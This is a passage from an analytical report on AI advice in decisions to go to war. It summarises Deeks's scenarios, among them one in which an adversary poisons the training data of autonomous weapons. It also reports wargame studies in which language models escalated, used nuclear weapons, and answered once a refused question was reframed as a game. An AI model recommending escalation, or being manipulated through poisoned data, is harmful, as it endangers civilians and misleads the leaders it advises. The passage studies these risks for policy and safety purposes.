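Assaad and Williams group the remaining technical problems under three kinds of complexity. Interactive and nonlinear complexity arises when parts of a system depend on one another, so that an error spreads and has effects out of proportion to its cause. In their imagined system, a mistaken threat analysis reaches the leader twice, first as a warning and then as the premise of the proposed plan. A leader who didn't know that both came from the same analysis could think the plan confirmed the warning.

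Software complexity comes from models that learn from data and give probable answers through steps that are hard to follow. When such a model produces something unexpected, its users may be unable to tell whether it has made an error or detected a real but unusual event. This is a particular problem for warnings of war, which are nearly always unexpected. Assaad and Williams add that the unpredictability has limits, because a machine can't do more than its functions and capabilities allow. A forecasting tool won't launch a missile by itself, but its output may give a leader a bad reason to launch one.

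Dynamic complexity refers to problems of speed and scale. AI spreads and changes faster than regulators can respond, and the data within a system can differ in age. A six-hour-old satellite image may arrive alongside an intercept from ten minutes ago. If the software treats both as current, it could count the same battalion once at its base and again at the border. Political change can also make older training data obsolete.

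Assaad and Williams want trained experts to review the safety of AI systems that advise on going to war before governments use them. They apply engineering reasoning to a hypothetical system, so they identify ways it could fail but don't show how common each failure would be. They also worry that people who read the output may trust it too much or too little.

### Poisoned data and rival machines

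Ashley Deeks, one of the lawyers in Erskine's project, analyzes three scenarios in which a state's AI starts a fight by accident. In each, State A has deployed armed autonomous underwater vehicles to defend itself.

The first system is flawed. Two warships from State B pass lawfully through State A's territorial sea, and the vehicles misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink the ships. The fault might lie in the training data, weak tests, a threshold that developers set too low, or a decision to use the vehicles somewhere unsuitable, and the developers may never find out which.

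In the second scenario, State B poisons the data that State A's vehicles learn from, so that they detect threats that don't exist. The vehicles misidentify a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and registered in neighbouring State C as a naval vessel about to attack. They fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in State C. State B knew that something like this could happen, but may not have wanted it.

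In the third, every machine works as its makers intended:

1. State A's vehicles detect State B's vehicles just outside State A's territorial sea. They move closer and use active sonar to learn about them.
2. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, because their developers trained them to do so.
3. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source.
4. State B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots towards them, and sink State A's vehicles.

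Both states had tested their vehicles, but neither had expected them to meet another uncrewed system. Inspecting either design alone might not have revealed the danger.

These machines fire without human approval, but advice could go wrong in the same ways. An adversary that knew which public posts or commercial images a warning system was trained on could plant examples to make its own preparations look routine. Two governments' systems could also push each other toward escalation. One might classify a rival's higher alert as preparation for attack and recommend a higher alert at home, which the rival's system would then classify the same way. People would approve each step, so this would unfold more slowly than an underwater skirmish and give leaders a chance to stop it. In another brief for Erskine's report, Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University expects competition for AI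 superiority in nuclear command to become an arms race that makes decisions on nuclear use less predictable and easier to misread. Her argument comes from deterrence theory, and nobody has been able to test it on real nuclear forces.

### How often language models escalate

Most experiments on AI advice in a crisis use large language models, because researchers can give them a scenario and record what they recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Schneider, Juan-Pablo Rivera and four co-authors, was among the first to do this with a wargame. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 era in three starting situations, running each simulation ten times. All five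 models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual later training from human feedback.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models several times.

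Newer models have produced both more alarming and more reassuring results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. He ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total, across seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. A side's action could differ from its announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

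| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, though it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. No model chose any of the eight options to make a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

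*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models recommended using nuclear weapons far less often. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording, put every question to eight American and Chinese models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended not escalating 58 per cent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats more often than nuclear use, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

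Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should augment human judgement, not replace it. Scale AI sells AI to the military and so has an interest in these results, but the researchers have released their scenarios, prompts and answers for others to check.

A third experiment made a nuclear strike as attractive as possible. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival has none. Launching wins the game at once with no risk of retaliation, and Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or ahead, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always launched, even when Alpha was going to win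 anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, working in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing but never when it was level or ahead. Touchent had presented the decision as a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

All three experiments included GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Model generation can't explain the difference, so the set-up must account for most of it. Calling a model warlike or peaceful therefore makes little sense without describing the task it was given.

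### What changes the recommendation

An AI's goal seems to matter a great deal. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

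In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blamed escalation on training data that contain much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives instead. They concede that a few runs of each version can't show which explanation is right, especially because their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a menu. Both explanations could be true, since a model's goal could determine which parts of its training data it draws on.

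Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. A planner who tells a model that the government must act before dawn could still change its advice.

The language a model uses can also affect whether it launches. When Alpha was comfortably ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to write its reasoning. Launches fell from 93 per cent with English reasoning to 37 per cent with Japanese. In Japanese the model often mentioned moral concerns and lost lives, which the prompt did not mention.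 Five of the nine models showed no such effect, and most of those five launched in almost any circumstances.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, changing the name of the country they were advising. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. The researchers don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some do threaten early use.

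Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for a result from November 2026. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told each model that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of its own side's civilians, and that destroying the battery would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Playing the United States, it struck China 10 times out of 12, but as China it never struck the United States. The test was informal and small, and the pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, but the result suggests that newer models can still have this kind of fault.

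Users can also push recommendations towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. Making the model's word choices less random cut its average score by up to 48 per cent. When they asked it to write down ways of calming the situation before acting, the score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and there were no nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model so much more cautious, a careless or hawkish prompt might make it more aggressive. A minister reading the result would probably never see the prompt.

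Some of the variation is due to chance. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, models asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A government could use these findings to check its own software inexpensively. Officials could ask the same question several times, reword it, translate it and swap the countries' names. If the recommendation changes when no relevant fact has changed, the software isn't tracking the facts as meaningful control requires. Passing this check would not prove that the advice was good, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

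### From simulated crises to real advice

These experiments involved no real deaths, and all of them simplified the decision. In Jensen and colleagues' questions, models couldn't consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. When the researchers let models reject the listed options in a sample of the escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, models that rejected the list tended to combine options or attach conditions, for instance by backing diplomacy with pressure. Payne's games gave the players opposing interests and always ended with one side winning. Even people play wargames more aggressively than they would govern, according to League and Dawson, because games encourage players to act.

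*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the London defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which escalation often remained limited. The most common results were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining under severe damage.

Comparisons with people are scarce. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students at American universities had received in four exercises, which concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in roughly 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both students and models chose harsher actions in the second round, as measured on a six-level scale of severity, though the models justified theirs mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. Gemini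 and Claude escalated most sharply, while ChatGPT changed comparatively little. The students weren't officials, and the study measured how often the models matched them, not whether either chose well. Lamparth's comparison with experts doesn't show that either. These experiments therefore give no reason to think that models handle a crisis better than people do, and only limited evidence that they handle it worse.

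Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames using language models should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. When models play the adversaries and also decide what happens next, he argues, their language determines both what each side attempts and what happens as a result. He lists "decision laundering" and a failure of strategic imagination among the dangers. Matlin still thinks such games are useful as stress tests that expose a system's faults before it influences a decision. The experiments so far are best read as stress tests of this kind. They show that capable models can recommend very dangerous actions for trivial reasons, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to do so in a particular ministry, with that ministry's documents, instructions and staff.

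### Where AI could make a crisis safer

The strongest argument for AI advice in a crisis is that leaders already misread one another. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes hope that AI could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear. In their brief for Erskine's report, they call this ability "security dilemma sensibility", which also includes accepting that one's own actions may have helped to cause that fear. AI might support it by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, such as a rival raising its alert level after each of one's own military exercises and then lowering it again.

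Wheeler and Holmes develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Able Archer incident of 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders. They insist on direct contact between leaders because software can't build the trust that has helped end past crises. These thought experiments can't show that the software would have detected the right pattern or that leaders would have listened to its advice.

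Payne's games offer some evidence on the first point. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral just as clearly but then launched a large nuclear campaign to avoid looking weak. The models' forecasts of their opponents were fairly accurate for most of a game but were badly wrong when an opponent departed from its past behaviour near a deadline. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted a less extreme move. A leader might therefore do better to ask such a system for several explanations of a rival's behaviour than for a single prediction or a plan.

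In his brief for Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala separates safer from riskier uses of AI in nuclear warning. He gives priority to calculating how forces could evade an incoming attack and to spotting anomalies that would help verify arms control agreements. Better anomaly detection could also make a state more confident that enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, which would give it less reason to fire early. An error in these tasks moves a missile launcher needlessly or sends an inspector after a false lead, whereas a false warning of attack may lead a leader to retaliate for a strike that never happened. But a rival could mistake even an evasive manoeuvre for preparation to attack, so the safer uses can still cause the problem in Deeks's third scenario.

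Zala is particularly concerned about strategic non-nuclear weapons, such as precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, which already make nuclear deterrence more fragile. An ally without nuclear weapons may own these weapons or supply warning data to a nuclear power. Zala would therefore extend risk assessments to such allies, and he recommends that governments talk regularly about where the dangers and red lines are.

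### When a machine's mistake makes a state responsible

If AI causes an unjustified attack, Deeks concludes in Erskine's report, the state has probably committed a wrong under international law, unless it made "an honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or another recognised excuse applies. One is force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to meet an obligation. Deeks calls her conclusions tentative because states have said little about how much care the law requires before they act in self-defence.

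On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself only if an armed attack actually occurs, so using force in the mistaken belief that it is under attack is a violation, however careful the state was. But after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and Britain, France, Japan and several others seemed to agree. The scholar Marko Milanovic would excuse only honest and reasonable mistakes made in on-the-spot defence, when there is no time to deliberate.

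Deeks argues that before relying on AI in self-defence, a reasonable state would train the system on enough good data and test it during development and in realistic conditions, taking into account that it may meet another country's machines. The state would also protect the system from hacking and poisoned data and carry out a thorough legal review. Her more demanding checks are to require very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it, and run it against an opposing system before deployment. If governments think this is more than reasonableness requires, Deeks proposes that they adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution".

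| Scenario | Under ordinary reasonableness | With Deeks's extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | State A may not have committed a wrong if it can show that it took reasonable precautions | State A probably fell short, because the checks should have revealed the fault |
| Poisoned system | State A is probably responsible if the poisoning came before its weapons review. If it came later and security was reasonable, State A may have an excuse | State A is probably responsible unless its security was very strong and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attacker's skill |
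| Rival systems | Both states probably acted unreasonably, since such encounters are now foreseeable | The same conclusion is easier to reach |

State B may be responsible in the poisoning case too. If it could foresee that the vehicles would fire missiles, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C.

The state that made the mistake also has to stop it from growing into a war. In the poisoning case, State A would need to contact State C immediately and perhaps share forensic evidence, because State C might otherwise strike back. Deeks says a state should switch off a faulty system and test it again, and notes that the state may owe compensation even for an excusable error. Adversaries may forgive an error by a human more readily than one by a machine, so she advises governments to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people.

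Whether the use of AI makes a legal difference depends on whether the law on going to war excuses reasonable mistakes. If it does, the software's training, testing and security are evidence of whether a government's mistake was reasonable. On a strict reading, AI makes no legal difference, because the law concerns only whether an armed attack happened or was imminent, not how the government came to believe it.

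Deeks presumes that the same result would follow if State A had acted on a decision-support system's advice instead of letting the vehicles decide. Such a state would find it especially hard to show that it had acted reasonably. Assaad and Williams doubt that anyone can realistically test such a system before a real crisis, so the state could hardly show very high confidence in it from test results alone. It would need other evidence, such as reports from sources the software hadn't used. A cabinet with two days to decide would have no excuse for not looking for that evidence, though a crew with seconds to respond might.

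## How people and organisations come to defer to AI advice

A cabinet may accept an AI forecast without checking it, even when it has two days to do so. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission), as when a government strikes after a false alarm. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), as when a government ignores a real military build-up that its software did not flag.

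People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They rely on their own judgement over a machine's advice, despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Bode lists the same disaster among those that problems with automated air defence helped cause. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew can depend on a machine for almost all its information and still overrule it when it is right.

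### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both errors in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's.

1. Each person practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right.
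2. Ten more aircraft followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the identifying features hidden.
3. After most answers, the person received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.
4. The person could then keep the first answer or change it.

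People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. A human analyst persuaded them more often than an algorithm when both were fully tested, but less often when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-tested algorithm to a human beginner. Information about testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. Self-confidence also mattered, as people who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

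This reliance rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. On this explanation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned when to check. If so, a short briefing on AI could make a wary adviser overconfident.

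The curve measures how often people changed their minds, which was sometimes the right thing to do. A better sign of good judgement is the share of changes after AI advice that were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about half for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The top of the curve also depends on few experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

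In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice for the easier aircraft, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. For the rounds where the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

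Cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to evidence that an adviser was reliable. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was fully tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. They cared little whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues had also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the rates were almost identical, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The published totals make this doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each saw five easy aircraft, with AI advice on about 45 per cent of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds.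 The published total is 1,592, so the count seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people who were already right and had no reason to change.

The finding on automation bias is more robust. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so wrong advice probably contradicted a correct first answer more often among cadets. Even so, cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often than the public did.

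It is unclear why the cadets did better than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, though they say they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets all attended an American academy, and 72 per cent were men. Once the analysis separated being a cadet from knowing about AI, that knowledge no longer predicted who made mistakes. Selection, discipline or general military training may have protected the cadets more than what they had learned about algorithms.

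### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

Two Israeli experiments came closer to real military work. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

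The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers often assume it without evidence. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Its result on detailed information is also a concern, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice can do so even when the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

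### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine scenarios that varied in nine features. A computer set each feature at random, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of one feature by averaging over the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, so full autonomy lowered trust by about 0.09.

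| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Control | Fully autonomous instead of shared | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |

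It made no clear difference whether the system operated on land, in the air or in space, or whether Russia or China had it too. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but he asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army was already using a new AI technology against a powerful enemy, so their answers concern how to fight. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that doubters repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He also measured officers' stated trust, and people who say they distrust a system may still follow it when they are busy. Even so, the finding that officers trusted AI most for intelligence collection is notable, because AI already influences decisions on war indirectly through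 intelligence.

### From these samples to a cabinet

None of these experiments included a head of government or a minister. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by pointing out that low-ranking personnel would identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". This defence is reasonable, but it also limits what the aircraft test can show about presidents. The cadets were about 22 years old and decades away from advising a president. Lushenko's officers are much closer to that role, since the US military will choose its generals and admirals from among them.

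Ministers may differ from all these groups. Many use chatbots but have no technical training, which could place them near the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where reliance was highest. Their general opinion of AI may also shape how they treat its military advice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for its military uses, including decision support. But politicians who have received many bad briefings may be harder to persuade than cadets.

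The tasks differ even more than the people. Someone identifying an aircraft works alone for a few seconds on a question with a known answer, while a cabinet argues for hours or days about a foreign leader's intentions, which can't be identified from physical features. Participants in the experiments were also told when advice came from an algorithm. Ministers often read papers that don't mention the software behind them, as readers of the false report on the Chinese ship probably did. If leaders don't know that an algorithm was involved, algorithm aversion can't make them more cautious.

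### Two risks to restraint

Toni Erskine describes two dangers that AI advice may pose for leaders who sincerely accept the rules on going to war. The first, which she calls the risk of misplaced responsibility, is that leaders who rely on a system may feel that the duty of restraint no longer rests with them, although a machine can't take it over. The second, the risk of predicted permissibility, is that a forecast makes an uncertain judgement look settled and a war look more acceptable than it is.

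Predicted permissibility arises because the ethical tests for going to war require forecasts. A government has to judge whether peaceful means could still work, whether the war would do more harm than good, and whether it has a reasonable chance of success. Software might estimate that sanctions have a 10 per cent chance of working and that a war would last six weeks, reducing a wide range of possible futures to a single figure in each case. Officials may then treat the figures as the test itself, so that war counts as a last resort once the predicted success of sanctions falls below some threshold.

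Nobody has measured either risk in a government. The Israeli experiment gives some reason to doubt the first. Participants were less willing to approve the most harmful strikes on an algorithm's advice, and one might expect the opposite if the algorithm relieved them of responsibility. But a single test couldn't detect a feeling that develops over years of use. A leader who already wants a war might also cite a forecast as cover without believing it, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from real deference.

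### When the organisation defers

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis of Vanderbilt University have extended the concern from individual leaders to the state. They expect AI to contribute at many points in a decision and to become part of the procedure, so that a meeting could not simply leave it out. They call this "Borgs in the org", a phrase from management research that refers to the part-human, part-machine Borg of *Star Trek*. Their argument is conceptual. They have not observed a government that works this way, and they ask others to test the idea.

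Erskine and Davis fear that a state would become less able to learn from past decisions by reviewing them and then changing its own rules and habits. Their example of such learning is Britain's Iraq Inquiry. It concluded in 2016 that military action in 2003 had not been a last resort, and it led officials to revise how the government makes national security decisions. Erskine and Davis think AI could obstruct this kind of learning in four ways.

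New AI systems would disrupt deliberation. Executives at Rhombus Power, which sells forecasting software, have urged Washington to reorganise processes "designed around the inputs of human beings". Erskine and Davis reply that those processes include reviews and lines of accountability that could be lost in the reorganisation, though they accept that this damage may be temporary.

AI could also hide steps in the reasoning, because a record of a system's output shows what it recommended but not why. If officials had kept the exact model, instructions and data, an inquiry could partly overcome this by rerunning the model with different inputs, a test it can't perform on a minister's memory.

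A third danger is that deference becomes part of procedure. An office might shorten its checks on AI forecasts because they are usually right, and later drop the checks. A sceptical official who joined afterwards would have no opportunity to object. Mistakes could also accumulate as each level of the hierarchy accepts AI-based material from the level below.

This part of the argument has the most support from other work. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can lead to bad results even when no individual is biased. They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. A warning system that performs well through years of peace might therefore encourage the most deference just before the first real crisis.

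The dispute over Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza also concerns procedure. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham's report that officers normally spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of hasty decisions were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In either case, the organisation determined how much officers checked. This may be why an experiment on individual soldiers can find no automation bias while accounts of the war describe people approving targets almost automatically.

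Finally, Erskine and Davis argue that software trained on past events would lead organisations to plan much as they have before. Organisations already resist change, and a model that ranks options by their resemblance to earlier cases would give little weight to an approach that nobody has tried. Human analysts rely on precedent too, and officials can ask a language model for unfamiliar ideas, so this effect would depend a good deal on how they used the system. If all four effects occurred together, the state would suffer what Erskine and Davis call "institutional atrophy". It would respond less to criticism from other states, and therefore less to the rules on going to war, even if its leaders kept praising those rules.

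### Better intuition or weaker judgement

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that AI could strengthen the advice that military commanders give to political leaders. She starts from a study based on 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and staff officers, which found that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. A US Army handbook tells commanders who are extremely short of time that they may develop only one course of action, and says that the choice is often intuitive. Vold thinks software could help here in three ways:

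- It could compare terrain, weather, forces and risks to civilians across many courses of action, and rank them for the commander.
- It could produce forecasts and diagrams that improve the commander's mental picture of how a battle might develop.
- It could detect tiredness and stress through wearable devices. Vold recalls that President Bush's advisers met the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with "eyes puffy from lack of sleep".

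Vold doesn't recommend that governments adopt such systems, and leaves it to others to weigh the benefits against the risks. She says good intuition takes practice in a particular field and a setting in which it is safe to fail. Commanders get such practice with manoeuvres, in exercises, but almost nobody gets it with starting wars. Software might therefore improve their estimates of what their forces can do more than their sense of whether to fight. A drawback of ranking options is that leaders may never hear about those near the bottom. Monitoring leaders' fatigue is easier to accept because it involves no judgement about the enemy, but their sleep data would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and Vold warns that monitoring could feel coercive without consent.

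Renic thinks AI will damage the judgement it is supposed to help. He considers the principles that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and should not use limited force, such as a drone strike, if escalation is likely. Both seem suited to calculation, and he concedes that people have a dismal record on such questions. For example, in 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

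Forecasting whether a war will succeed requires a definition of success. For Ukraine, Renic notes, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Wars with such different aims are a poor basis for predicting one another, and no data set captures morale, will or luck. Even a correct forecast may be about the wrong outcome. Renic thinks a decision-support system would surely have predicted NATO's quick victory in Libya in 2011. That prediction would have been correct, but Libya then collapsed politically and slave markets appeared on its coast.

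Renic wants leaders to keep what he calls a tragic sensibility, an acceptance that foresight has limits and that force can't remedy every injustice. He fears that optimised advice will replace this with a belief that war is a technical problem. Such advice may also encourage action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing, which he illustrates with goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they could stay where they are. But he also describes how American officials in Vietnam trusted body counts and other statistics without any machine learning, so excluding AI from decisions about war would not by itself preserve wisdom.

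The disagreement depends on what commanders and ministers would do with a ranked list or a percentage. Vold expects them to treat it as one more piece of evidence, while Renic expects them to gradually stop deliberating. The experiments with cadets and Israeli soldiers support Vold's view for single decisions by trained individuals, but they have little bearing on Renic's fear about habits that form over years.

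Renic wants governments to test for "suffocation points", places in the chain of decision where people can no longer exercise meaningful human control. He takes control to include the inclination to reason morally as well as the ability to override the system. He doesn't specify a method, but a government could run a crisis exercise in which the organisers plant errors in the AI forecasts and shorten the deadline each round. Observers would record who noticed the errors, whether they spoke up, and whether the plan changed because of it. If officials caught errors when they had two days but missed them when they had six hours, the government would know roughly how much time its people need to catch them.

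## Responsibility for decisions that AI has shaped

Suppose a government starts a war because its officials missed an error in a forecast. The head of government relied on an intelligence assessment, the analysts who wrote it relied on software, and the engineers who built the software had never heard of the disputed border. A responsibility gap exists if a machine has shaped a harmful decision in a way that makes it unfair to hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias described such gaps in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow extended the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007.

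Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, wants to close this gap in decisions to use force. Taken together with her conference paper *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) and her brief for Erskine's policy report, the article supports an argument in five steps:

1. AI systems are not moral agents, so they can't bear responsibility for what they recommend or do.
2. The systems are opaque and many people have a hand in them, so responsibility for a machine's decision doesn't settle on any one individual.
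3. It is ethically unacceptable for a state to use lethal force when there is no responsible person to blame for any wrongdoing.
4. People must therefore take responsibility for the output of a system that can't bear it. Sienknecht calls this proxy responsibility.
5. An AI department, which she also calls an AI oversight body, would create the conditions in which individuals can take on that responsibility, so states should set one up.

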